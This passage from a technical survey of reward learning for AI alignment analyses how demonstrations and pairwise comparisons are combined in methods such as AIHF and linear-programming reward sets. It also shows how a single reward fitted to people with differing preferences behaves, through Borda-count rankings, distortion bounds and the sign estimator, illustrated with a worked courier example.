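Li and colleagues call their alternative Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback, or AIHF. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ of a reward $R_\theta$ that maximise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\alpha$ the weight on demonstrations. The policy $\pi_\theta$ solves the problem in step 3 for the reward $R_\theta$, so every change to the reward also changes the policy.

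The comparison term is easy to improve, because it needs only the rewards of two answers. The demonstration term contains the familiar denominator, a sum over every possible answer. Its gradient turns out to be simple, though:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

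The update raises the reward of the demonstrated answer and lowers the reward of answers the current policy would give. The program can estimate the second part of the update by sampling answers from the policy, without listing every possible answer.

The samples have to come from the current policy. In the courier example with three paces and $\lambda = 1$, demonstrations from a customer with $w = 1$ have an average pace of 0.58. At $w = 0$ the policy's average pace is 0, so the update raises $w$. At $w = 2$ the average is 0.85, so the update lowers it. The updates stop at $w = 1$, where the two averages match. If the samples kept coming from the original random policy, the gap would stay at 0.58 and $w$ would grow without bound.

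In practice the program alternates between improving the policy for a while under the current reward and adjusting the reward. Each adjustment uses a demonstration, an answer from the policy and a comparison. Li and colleagues prove that this converges to a point where small changes to the reward no longer improve the fit, though another reward may fit better overall.

In their October 2026 review, Zeng and colleagues replace the difference between the demonstration's reward and the reward of the model's own answer with the log-sigmoid of that difference, because the difference itself can grow without limit. This amounts to labelling each demonstration as the winner over the model's answer. It brings back the problem from the previous section that such labels push the reward differences towards zero once the model imitates the demonstrator well.

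### The weight and the starting model

With $\alpha = 0$, AIHF becomes the usual reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning. As $\alpha$ grows, the demonstrations have more influence on the reward. A natural value for $\alpha$ is the number of demonstrations divided by the number of comparisons, which gives every recorded choice equal weight. This is sensible if all the choices are equally reliable. If demonstrators are careless, their choices should count for less, but the datasets alone are not enough to determine how much less.

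The demonstration and comparison terms treat the starting model $\pi_0$ inconsistently. The demonstration term assumes that people choose in proportion to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R/\lambda}$, so the reward only has to account for how the demonstrations differ from $\pi_0$. The comparison term leaves $\pi_0$ out, so the reward has to account for the whole preference. Both Li and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues note that the standard Bradley–Terry term follows from their model when the starting distribution is uniform, but a language model's distribution is far from uniform.

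Suppose $\pi_0$ already imitates the customer and goes fast rather than normal 73% of the time. Fitting the demonstrations alone then gives a reward difference of 0, while fitting the comparisons alone gives 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and equal weights, the joint fit gives 0.56, even though the customer was perfectly consistent. The usual practice of starting from a model already trained on the same demonstrations makes this conflict worse.

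### The menu behind a written answer

Neither written answers nor comparisons determine the level of the reward, because adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt changes neither likelihood. With language models, the reference action that Zeng and colleagues use to fix the level could be a blank reply, with a reward of zero for every prompt. Without a fixed level, a score of 3 for a recipe and 1 for a poem does not show that the recipe is better, because the two answer different prompts. This does not affect training, because the model only chooses among answers to the same prompt.

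A more serious problem is that the demonstration likelihood assumes complete information about the available choices, as Zeng and colleagues point out. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size they give for Llama 3, can produce more than $10^{510}$ different answers of 100 tokens. The person who wrote the demonstration considered perhaps three of them, and nobody recorded which. The formula therefore uses every possible answer, weighted by how likely the starting model is to write it.

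This treats answers that never occurred to the writer as answers the writer rejected. Someone might solve a geometry problem with a page of algebra because they did not think of a three-line proof. If the model finds the short proof, the demonstration term tends to lower that proof's reward. An annotator who saw both solutions might well have preferred the short one, and a comparison would record that preference, because we know which options the annotator chose between.

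Adding comparisons doesn't repair the demonstration term, however; it only gradually reduces that term's effect on the estimate. For the customer with $w = 1$ whose courier had its fast gear locked during demonstrations, the estimate from demonstrations was about −0.4. With an equal number of comparisons between fast and normal runs, answered correctly under the model, the joint estimate is −0.04. With ten comparisons per demonstration, it rises to 0.67.

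### Results with language models and robots

Li and colleagues first tested AIHF on Pythia language models from 2023, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using Anthropic's dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used 10,000 preferred answers from that dataset as demonstrations and scored the results with a separate, publicly available reward model. For the model with 1 billion parameters, AIHF scored 1.17 with 5,000 comparisons, while the usual sequence scored 0.71. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90. The gap narrowed, as one would expect if demonstrations mainly make up for scarce comparisons, but each score averages only three runs.

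The larger test used Mistral 7B, also from 2023, with 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons. AIHF averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics, compared with 59.5% for the starting model and 63.2% for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Li and colleagues also list Zephyr, at 61.7%, as the RLHF model, but its developers trained it with DPO, so the larger test did not compare AIHF with the usual three steps. The benchmarks also measure something rather different from what people prefer.

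The reward models themselves are a more direct test. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher:

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 95.1% | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| Comparisons and demonstrations | 94.4% | 55.4% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

The whole gain comes from reasoning. Demonstrations may have supplied information about reasoning that the comparisons lacked, but they added nothing noticeable elsewhere. According to Zeng and colleagues, the rejected answers paired with demonstrations in this test came from the base model. The results therefore show the benefit of converting demonstrations into comparisons, but not the effect of the alternating updates.

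The evidence on how much weight to give demonstrations is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues varied the weight in a simpler version of AIHF that has no separate reward model and becomes DPO when the weight is zero. The benchmark average rose from 63.5% to 63.8% to 64.3% as they cut the weight from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0001. If that trend continued to zero, DPO would score above 64.3%, but it scored only 63.2%. Noise or some other difference in training could account for much of the gap.

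The robot experiments are the clearest evidence for joint training. In three simulated walking and hopping tasks, the demonstrations were good but the comparisons involved only poor and middling runs. On Hopper, for example, demonstrations averaged a return of 3,560, preferred runs 3,025 and rejected runs 2,345. A reward model trained on those comparisons has to extrapolate to expert behaviour. The usual sequence started from a policy that imitated the demonstrations and failed to improve on it, while AIHF started from a random policy and ended up performing better than the usual sequence.

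Later evidence is mixed. The 2026 review reprints the reward-model scores above and shares several authors with the original paper, so it isn't independent confirmation. It adds a test with demonstrations alone, in which the program alternated between updating a reward and updating a policy. After two rounds, the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, rose from 5.37 to 6.60. A rival method that also learns from demonstrations and the model's own answers, but without a separate reward model, reached 6.16 after one round and fell to 3.29 after the second. The 2026 MAVRL experiments, on grid worlds and simple control tasks, are less encouraging for joint training, since using demonstrations and comparisons together rarely beat using the better of the two alone.

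### A set of rewards instead of one estimate

With little data, many rewards fit about equally well, and maximum likelihood returns one of them without showing how different the others are. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead returns the whole set of admissible rewards.

Their method describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The expected return is then the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies. The requirement that no other policy beat the demonstrator by more than a small slack $\epsilon_g$ becomes a set of linear inequalities. Each comparison adds another inequality, which requires the preferred run to return at least as much as the other, minus a slack $\epsilon_r$. The admissible rewards are those that satisfy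 every inequality, and standard linear-programming software can search them efficiently.

Suppose the courier's weights on speed and clearance both lie between 0 and 1, and the owner once preferred an extra unit of speed to an extra unit of clearance. With no slack, the admissible weights are all those with $w_s \ge w_c$. Two units of speed are then at least as good as one unit of clearance under every admissible reward, so the courier can safely act on that comparison. Whether one unit of speed is worth two of clearance is undetermined. Maximum likelihood would give the weights (1, 0), under which both comparisons favor speed, but the owner's preference supports only the first.

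Kim and colleagues prove that if the demonstrations cover the relevant behaviour well enough, the demonstrator is close to optimal under any reward in the set. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $N$ demonstrations, the possible shortfall is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{|S||A|/N}$, so four times as many demonstrations halve it.

Their guarantee for new comparisons is less secure. It implies with 95% confidence that, after 100 answers, a reward from the set will violate at most about 12% of new ones. But the proof treats the reward as if someone had picked it before seeing the answers. With enough states and actions, some reward can satisfy 100 answers from an annotator who flips a coin, but it will still violate about half of the next 100.

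A reward of zero everywhere is always consistent with the demonstrations, since it makes every policy optimal. To rule it out, Kim and colleagues suggest choosing the reward that gives the demonstrator the largest advantage over a random policy. Comparisons can also rule it out if people say how much better one run is than another, because the learner can then require a minimum gap between the two runs' total rewards.

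The method avoids the Boltzmann model, but it assumes that demonstrators are nearly optimal and works poorly with noisy answers. Suppose a customer prefers a fast run to a normal one in 73 of 100 comparisons. Those 73 answers require $w \ge -\epsilon_r$, and the other 27 require $w \le \epsilon_r$. A customer who preferred the normal run 73 times would produce the same set of allowed values for $w$. The inequalities discard the frequencies, which made noisy comparisons informative under the Boltzmann model.

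When people answer consistently, the inequalities can do better than maximum likelihood. Kim and colleagues give an example with three options, where the annotator always prefers the third to the second and the second to the first. If the data contain more than about 40 times as many comparisons of the first two options as of the last two, and the rewards have a limited range, maximum likelihood uses the range to separate the frequent pair and ranks the second option highest. With the inequalities, a single comparison of the second and third options is enough to prevent this.

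In simulations with ten states and two actions, the linear-programming methods generally recovered the best behaviour more accurately than maximum likelihood did with the same number of demonstrations. Adding comparisons helped, and answers on a continuous scale helped more. In the separate test with comparisons alone, the simulated annotators never made mistakes, which especially suits this method.

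### The same reward for writers and annotators

AIHF uses one reward in both terms of its objective, and Kim and colleagues keep only rewards that satisfy both sets of inequalities. Both methods therefore assume the people who wrote the demonstrations want the same things as the people who made the comparisons. The usual sequence adds the two rewards together, so its final policy can represent anyone's wishes only if the same assumption holds.

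In the Pythia experiments, the assumption was fairly safe because the demonstrations were answers that annotators had already preferred. In the Mistral experiments, ChatGPT wrote the demonstrations and GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so no person's reward was involved. With people, the assumption can fail, as it did in Atari, where the game tester and the contractors cared about different things. If one person always demonstrates fast runs and another always prefers slow ones, only $w = 0$ satisfies the inequalities without slack, which at least shows that something is wrong. Fitting a joint likelihood gives a compromise between the two, with no sign of the problem.

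## What a single reward fitted to several people represents

To see what kind of compromise a joint fit reaches, divide people into *user types*, groups whose members share one reward function. If type $k$ makes up a share $\alpha_k$ of the population and has the reward $R_k$, a randomly chosen person prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$p(a,b) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma\big(R_k(a) - R_k(b)\big),$$

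with every rationality coefficient set to 1. The *pooled reward* $\hat R$ is the single reward function that best fits choices from such a population. Anyone who fits one reward model to answers from many people computes a pooled reward, whether or not they had types in mind.

### When 70% of customers want speed

Suppose the courier's runs differ only in pace. For 70% of its customers the weight on pace is $w = 2$, and for the other 30% it is $w = -2$. All of them follow the Boltzmann model and answer truthfully. Their average weight is 0.8, but no kind of data gives that figure. (These are original calculations for the courier example, not results from a published study.)

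| Unlimited data from the mixed population | What the data show | Single weight that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of neighbouring paces | 65% prefer the faster run | 0.63 |
| Comparisons of fast with slow | 69% prefer the faster run | 0.41 |
| Comparisons of all three pairs, equally often | Both of the above | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | Average pace of 0.34 | 0.53 |

Customers who want speed prefer fast to normal 88% of the time, and the others do so 12% of the time. Across all customers this averages to 65%, or log-odds of 0.63. For fast against slow, the figures are 98% and 2%, which average to 69%. The log-odds are then 0.81 over two units of pace, or 0.41 per unit. However large the difference between two runs, about 30% of customers will favour the slower one, so the log-odds can never exceed $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85.

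A more flexible reward would not help. If each pace had its own number, the gaps from slow to normal and from normal to fast would both have to be 0.63. The gap from slow to fast would then be 1.26, but matching the data requires 0.81. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of such models.

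The demonstrations look even less like one person's. Someone with a weight of 0.53 would demonstrate the normal pace 30% of the time, but these customers do so only 12% of the time, because nearly everyone wants either fast or slow. If each pace had its own reward value, fitting the demonstrations would put fast 1.65 above normal and slow 0.84 above normal, making normal the worst pace. Comparisons put normal in the middle, as the average reward does.

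So the two sources can imply different rankings even though everyone answers truthfully and nobody makes more mistakes in one task than in the other. More data would only make each source's ranking more certain. Giving each source its own rationality coefficient, the usual remedy when they conflict, cannot help either, because no positive coefficient reverses a ranking.

The pooled reward gets the best pace right here, but it puts too little weight on pace, which can lead to wrong decisions. Suppose every customer values a signature on delivery at 0.6, and collecting one reduces pace by one unit. On average, customers would lose 0.8 and gain 0.6, so the courier should skip the signature. A courier that had learned the weight on pace from all three pairs, and the value of a signature separately, would compare a loss of 0.49 with a gain of 0.6 and stop to collect it.

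The analysis above assumes that the target is the average reward, as most of the literature does, though other aggregation rules are possible. It also assumes that a weight of 2 means the same thing for everyone, although we cannot separate how much someone cares from how carefully they choose by looking at their choices alone.

### The pooled reward ranks by Borda count

The *Borda count* of an option is the average probability that it wins a comparison against an option drawn at random from the whole menu, where a draw against itself counts as one half:

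$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{b} p(a,b),$$

with $m$ options in all. It is a rescaled version of a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if every pair is compared equally often and the model can give each option any reward, the pooled reward ranks the options exactly by Borda count.

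There is a short way to see why:

1. At the best fit, a small change to $\hat R(a)$ no longer improves the likelihood. For the Bradley–Terry model, this means that predicted wins equal actual wins for every option: $\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma(\hat R(a) - \hat R(b)) = \sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b)$.
2. Add one half to both sides, for $a$ against itself. The right side is now $m \cdot BC(a)$. The left side is $S(\hat R(a))$, where $S(t) = \sum_b \sigma(t - \hat R(b))$ is the same function for every option.
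3. $S$ increases with $t$, so the option with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward.

The usual penalty on large rewards adds another increasing term to the left side, which does not affect the argument. The published proof is by contradiction instead. The inequality signs in its last line are reversed, but the theorem holds.

Borda count and average reward can rank options differently even when the majority agrees with the average. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value option $a$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For option $b$, 90% value it at 3 and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values option $c$ at 2. Each person always chooses the option they value more.

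| Option | Average reward | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 6.0 | 60% against $b$, 60% against $c$ | 0.57 |
| $b$ | 2.8 | 40% against $a$, 90% against $c$ | 0.60 |
| $c$ | 2.0 | 40% against $a$, 10% against $b$ | 0.33 |

Option $a$ has by far the highest average and beats both $b$ and $c$, but the pooled reward ranks $b$ first because $b$ beats $c$ so often. Borda count depends on how many options someone ranks below $a$, not on how much better they think $a$ is.

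It also gives people a reason to lie. A customer who wants fast and fears that normal might win can claim to prefer slow to normal, which lowers normal's count without affecting fast's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues do identify a case in which pooling gives the right order. If people's deviations from the average reward are independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option, the pooled reward ranks options by their averages, apart from some unusual distributions. This assumption is plausible when the deviations are just noise. It is less plausible when people want different things, since they may agree about most options and disagree strongly about a few. For those cases, the paper proposes distributional preference learning, which gives each option a range of rewards instead of one number.

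### Which pairs people compare

Shirali and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where some options are sampled more often than others. The pooled reward then ranks options by how often each one beats an option drawn from the sampling distribution. They illustrate two consequences with small examples.

One concerns summaries, which three equally common types of reader want at different lengths:

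| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Types A and C both mildly prefer medium to short, and type B's strong preference for short counts as only one person's answer. The pooled reward of a medium summary is only 0.013 above that of the others. How much harm this does depends on how hard the language model optimises the pooled reward. If the model starts out equally likely to write each length and has a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1$, it would write medium summaries 34% of the time, compared with 26% under the average reward. With a very small penalty, it would write almost only medium summaries.

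Their other example has three answers to a prompt and two equally common types of people. Type A values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and type B values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, 5, compared with 4.5 for the first. Suppose the first two appear equally often in the dataset. The pooled reward correctly favours the second answer when the third makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but favours the first when the third makes up 4%.

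The second answer beats the first 50.2% to 49.8%, but the first beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats the third only 52% of the time. As the third answer becomes more common, those wins count for more, and the order of the first two flips when the third's share reaches about 3.7%. This happens without any change in people's preferences, and collecting more data at the same sampling rates would not help.

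These examples are delicately balanced, so Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in surveys by the Pew Research Center. For one question, 5,101 Americans reported how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing one of four answers from very likely to not at all likely. The researchers estimated a reward for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. Borda count ranked the third answer first, although every group ranked it second or third. The fourth answer had the highest average reward. Moderately changing how often each answer was sampled also changed the Borda winner. Because the researchers inferred the rewards from how many people gave each answer, and selected the question themselves, the case shows that the effect can arise with realistic numbers but not how common it is.

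Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a more general account that doesn't require types at all. For any source of comparisons, they show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals

$$\text{constant} + \sum_{\{a,b\}} n_{ab}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p(a,b)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(\hat R(a) - \hat R(b)\big)\Big),$$

where $n_{ab}$ is the share of comparisons that involve the pair and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the predicted choice probability is from the true one. If some reward reproduces all the probabilities, the fit finds it. Otherwise it finds the closest approximation, and is most accurate on the pairs that people compare most often. This explains why the courier's weight moves from 0.63 to 0.41 as the data shift from neighbouring paces to fast against slow.

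The formula also shows why a good fit is weak evidence that people agree. If the courier's customers compare only neighbouring paces, a weight of 0.63 reproduces every probability exactly, even though no customer has that weight and 30% want the opposite.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that a Bradley–Terry model always fits if the preferred answers to a prompt come from one source and the rejected answers come independently from another, such as a model that writes good answers and a model that writes bad ones. The fitted reward then describes how the two sources differ rather than what anyone wants, as it does when demonstrations are labelled as better than an agent's runs.

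### Distortion

How much could people lose, on average, if a system optimises the pooled reward? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, answer with a measure from voting theory. They scale each person's rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and let people choose by the Bradley–Terry model with coefficient $\beta$. The *distortion* of a method is

$$\sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average reward}}{\text{average reward of the learned policy}},$$

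with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half of what they could have had.

Their bounds depend on the quantity

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}},$$

which is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. It is 1.08 for $\beta = 1$, 2.5 for $\beta = 5$ and 5.0 for $\beta = 10$.

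| Method | Any policy allowed | Policy must stay near a starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least $D(\beta)$ | At least $D(\beta)$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | $D(\beta)$ | $D(\beta)$ |
| Pooled reward (standard RLHF) | More than $D(\beta)$, roughly $\beta$ or more when $\beta$ is large, and at most $D(\beta)^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

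Nash learning is an aggregation rule that looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat in comparisons on average.

The lower bound for all methods comes from a population whose comparisons don't help identify the best option. A small minority values one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority values the special option at 0 and everything else at a tiny amount. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits evenly, so a method can only find the special option by guessing. That option's average reward is still $D(\beta)$ times that of any other, because a full-strength preference shifts the win rate less than in proportion to its size.

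The bound gets worse as people become more consistent. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that as $\beta$ grows, answers follow the order of a person's rewards more reliably but reveal less about how strongly the person feels. When $\beta$ is small, the logistic curve is almost straight over the relevant range, so the win rate is close to a linear function of the average reward and the distortion approaches 1.

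The exponential case works like the example with three answers. Most comparisons involve an option $c$ that the starting model almost never produces, so the fitted rewards of $a$ and $b$ depend on how each does against $c$. A tiny minority that loves $b$ can make it beat $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does, even though the majority mildly likes $a$. The trained model can't depart far enough from the starting model to produce $c$, so it produces $b$, which has a higher fitted reward than $a$ but an exponentially smaller average reward.

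*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Nika Haghtalab, who also co-wrote the original paper, makes the exponential loss look less alarming. It shows that the loss comes from the mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model gives. In a case the paper treats as representative, the distortion of RLHF with capped rewards is roughly proportional to $\beta$ times the size of the mismatch on a logarithmic scale. When the two distributions of answers match, the distortion is of order $\beta$, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. Developers are close to this favourable case if they collect comparisons on their own model's current answers, but may not be if they reuse an old public dataset.

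Distortion is also a worst-case measure. The courier's rewards span four units, which corresponds to $\beta = 4$ and a worst-case distortion of at least about 2.1 for any method. But the pooled reward picks the fast pace, which has the highest average, so there is no loss in this case. In an experiment by Brodkey and colleagues with human ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and fell to 1.08 when the policy could depend on which groups a person belonged to. Four coffees are a limited test, but these losses are far smaller than the bounds for large $\beta$.

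### The sign estimator

Even if comparisons cannot reveal the average reward in general, they might under a reasonable assumption about how people differ. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) formalizes the obstacle. Let $L$ be a random person's reward for the first option minus their reward for the second. One comparison from each of many people reveals whether the average of $\sigma(\beta L)$ exceeds one half, but the first option has the higher average reward only if the average of $L$ exceeds zero. Either condition can hold without the other.

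*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives conditions under which the signs agree. It assumes that people's rewards are symmetric around the average, so deviations of the same size are equally common in both directions. Let one person's difference in reward between two options be $t + \epsilon$, where $t$ is the average difference and $\epsilon$ is that person's deviation. If $\epsilon$ is symmetric, the average of $\sigma(\epsilon)$ is exactly one half. Every person's probability rises with $t$, so the win rate exceeds one half exactly when $t$ is positive. This argument requires the deviations to be symmetric for the difference between two options, while the paper's general assumption, as written, only requires symmetry for each option separately. The normal distributions that economists commonly use for varied tastes satisfy both conditions.

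Under this assumption, the majority is right about which option has the higher average reward, but the size of the majority can still mislead. The sign estimator therefore ignores the size. It chooses the reward that agrees with as many answers as possible:

$$\hat R = \arg\max_R\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot \operatorname{sign}(R(a) - R(b))\,\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person preferred $a$ and −1 if they preferred $b$. In practice, the program replaces the sign with a smooth curve that it gradually steepens, and the rest of the training procedure stays the same. With linear rewards, the method recovers only the direction of the average weights. For a courier with speed and clearance, that is the rate at which the average customer trades one for the other. For a courier with pace alone, it is just whether faster is better.

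The sign estimator fixes two of the earlier examples and fails on one. It always ranks the second of the three answers first, however often the third appears. The theory guarantees this because the two types are equally common and differ from the average by equal and opposite amounts. The guarantee doesn't cover the other two populations, which are not symmetric. In the 10–3–2 example, the estimator still ranks $a$ first because $a$ beats both rivals. It fails on the summaries, where it chooses medium ones, which beat both short and long ones by 50.3% to 49.7%.

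It also fails when a majority weakly prefers one option and a minority strongly prefers the other. Aouad and colleagues describe such a population for two options, and the same problem can arise with the courier. Suppose 70% of customers have a weight of 1 and 30% have a weight of −10. The average weight is −2.3, which favours normal, but 51% of answers favour fast, so both the pooled reward and the sign estimator rank fast above normal.

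In such cases the standard fit gives strong preferences too little influence. For linear rewards and normally distributed differences in features, Aouad and colleagues show that the pooled weights are proportional to a weighted average of people's own weights. Each person counts in proportion to the variance of their answers, so people who hesitate count for more. As a person's own weight grows, this variance shrinks in proportion and their total influence levels off, so the paper's conclusion that the most confident people end up ignored goes too far. If differences in pace have a standard deviation of 1, a customer with a weight of −10 shifts the estimate about twice as much as one with a weight of 1, compared with ten times as much in a simple average.

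To measure the gain, Aouad and colleagues built 200 simulated people from interviews with real Americans. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each person was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a linear reward to each simulated person and treated the average as the truth. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was about 63° with the standard fit and 41° with the sign estimator. The standard fit disagreed with the true average on roughly 13% of pairs, and the sign estimator on just under 8%. The gap between the two methods widened when the simulated people differed more from one another.

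That is a useful gain from changing the loss function, and the simulated people had no built-in symmetry. But 41° is still a large error, and real people may well differ from the 200 simulated by a language model. The 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real feedback datasets, where the method predicted preferences more accurately than the standard fit. Those tests cannot measure the error in the average reward, because nobody knows the true average for real people.

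The method also needs more data to become precise. The upper bound on its error is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes eight times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for an ordinary fit to one person's answers.

Aouad and colleagues define the estimator only for comparisons. If we applied the same idea to demonstrations and ranked the courier's paces by how often customers demonstrate them, slow would still rank above normal.

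## Why anonymous comparisons do not reveal the separate rewards

If no single reward can describe customers who want different things, one could instead estimate a reward for each type of customer and the share of people of each type. Whether this is possible depends on what the data record. Many large preference datasets are anonymous or contain only a few answers per person. In the extreme case, each person answers only one question. The data then show only how often people prefer one option to another, and very different populations can produce the same frequencies.

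### Opposite preferences cancel out

A short proof comes from Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Suppose rewards are linear, half the population has weights $w$, and the other half has the opposite weights, $-w$. If the features of two options differ by $d$, the share of people who prefer the first is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(w \cdot d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-w \cdot d) = \tfrac12,$$

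because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. Every comparison splits evenly, whatever $w$ is. If half the courier's customers have a weight of 2 on pace and half have −2, the courier gets the same data as if the weights were 5 and −5, or as if nobody cared about pace at all.

They also simulated a population with this problem. Each user had one of three personalities and made a single choice between two phrases. The first two personalities were exact opposites, with 30% of users each. A program then tried to find the hidden groups and train a language model for each. Its best models predicted the choices of the two opposed groups with only 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for the third group. Models trained on plenty of data from each group, with the groups labelled, reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposed pair, so the preferences could be learned when each user's group was known.

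### What the comparisons determine

The cancellation also happens when the two sides are unequal. Let $f(w)$ be the density of weights in the population. Since $\sigma(z) - \tfrac12$ is an odd function, meaning that it changes sign when $z$ does, the share of people who prefer the first option is

$$P(d) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \int \big[f(w) - f(-w)\big]\,\big(\sigma(w \cdot d) - \tfrac12\big)\, dw.$$

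Comparisons therefore depend only on the difference between the densities at $w$ and $-w$. Adding the same number of people at both points pulls every comparison towards an even split, exactly as adding people who answer at random would.

In the earlier example, 70% of the courier's customers have a weight of 2 and 30% have a weight of −2. The 30% cancel against an equal number on the other side, which leaves 40% with a weight of 2 and 60% who might as well toss a coin. The comparisons are the same in all three of these towns:

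| Customers | Prefer fast to normal | Prefer fast to slow | Average return if the courier always goes fast | Average return if each customer gets their favourite pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% with weight 2, 30% with weight −2 | 65.2% | 69.3% | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 40% with weight 2, 60% with weight 0 | 65.2% | 69.3% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 40% with weight 2, 30% with weight 5, 30% with weight −5 | 65.2% | 69.3% | 0.8 | 3.8 |

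The courier company would want to know which town it is in, because letting customers choose the pace would be worth a lot in the first and third towns and nothing in the second. A courier that always goes fast harms 30% of customers in the first town and nobody in the second. From the comparisons, the company can learn only that between 0% and 30% of its customers want a slower courier, not how strongly they want it.

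Economists studied this problem long before developers of language models did. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) considers people who choose by a threshold rule instead of the logistic formula, and their choices also reveal only the difference in density between opposite weights. The paper also notes, citing Ichimura and Thompson, that the whole density is identifiable if all the weights lie on one side of some plane through zero. This holds, for example, if everyone prefers a lower price.

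The same condition helps the courier if its runs vary in clearance as well as speed. Suppose every customer gives clearance a weight of 1, while 70% give speed a weight of 2 and 30% give it −2. The opposite of a customer with weights (2, 1) would have weights (−2, −1) and want the courier to pass close to pedestrians. No customer wants that, so no customer's preferences fully cancel another's. In a second town, 40% of customers have weights (2, 1) and 60% have weights (0, 1). When one run has an extra unit of speed and the same clearance, customers in both towns prefer it 65% of the time. When it has an extra unit of both speed and clearance, they prefer it 75% of the time in the first town and 82% in the second.

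The argument requires only that nobody is indifferent and nobody's weights are the exact opposite of anyone else's, which is a weaker condition than having a dividing plane. Under this condition, if the options vary enough to determine $f(w) - f(-w)$ everywhere, the positive part of this difference adds up to 100% of the population and so accounts for everyone. In the town with weights of 2 and −2, it adds up to only 40%. The other 60% could be any mixture of indifferent people and equal numbers of people with opposite weights.

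### When comparisons reveal the average reward

All three towns in the table have the same average weight, 0.8, because people with equal and opposite weights add nothing to the average. Comparisons can therefore reveal the average weight even when they can't reveal the separate weights, as long as the options can differ by very small amounts.

The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, with a slope of $\tfrac14$. For a small difference in pace $d$, a customer with weight $w$ prefers the faster run with probability of about $\tfrac12 + wd/4$. Averaging over customers gives

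$$P(d) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{d}{4}\,\mathbb{E}[w],$$

so the average weight is four times the slope of the choice probability at $d = 0$. In the courier's town, 51.99% of customers would prefer a run that is faster by 0.1, which gives an estimate of 0.797. The same calculation with neighbouring paces, which differ by a full unit, gives only 0.61, because the curve flattens.

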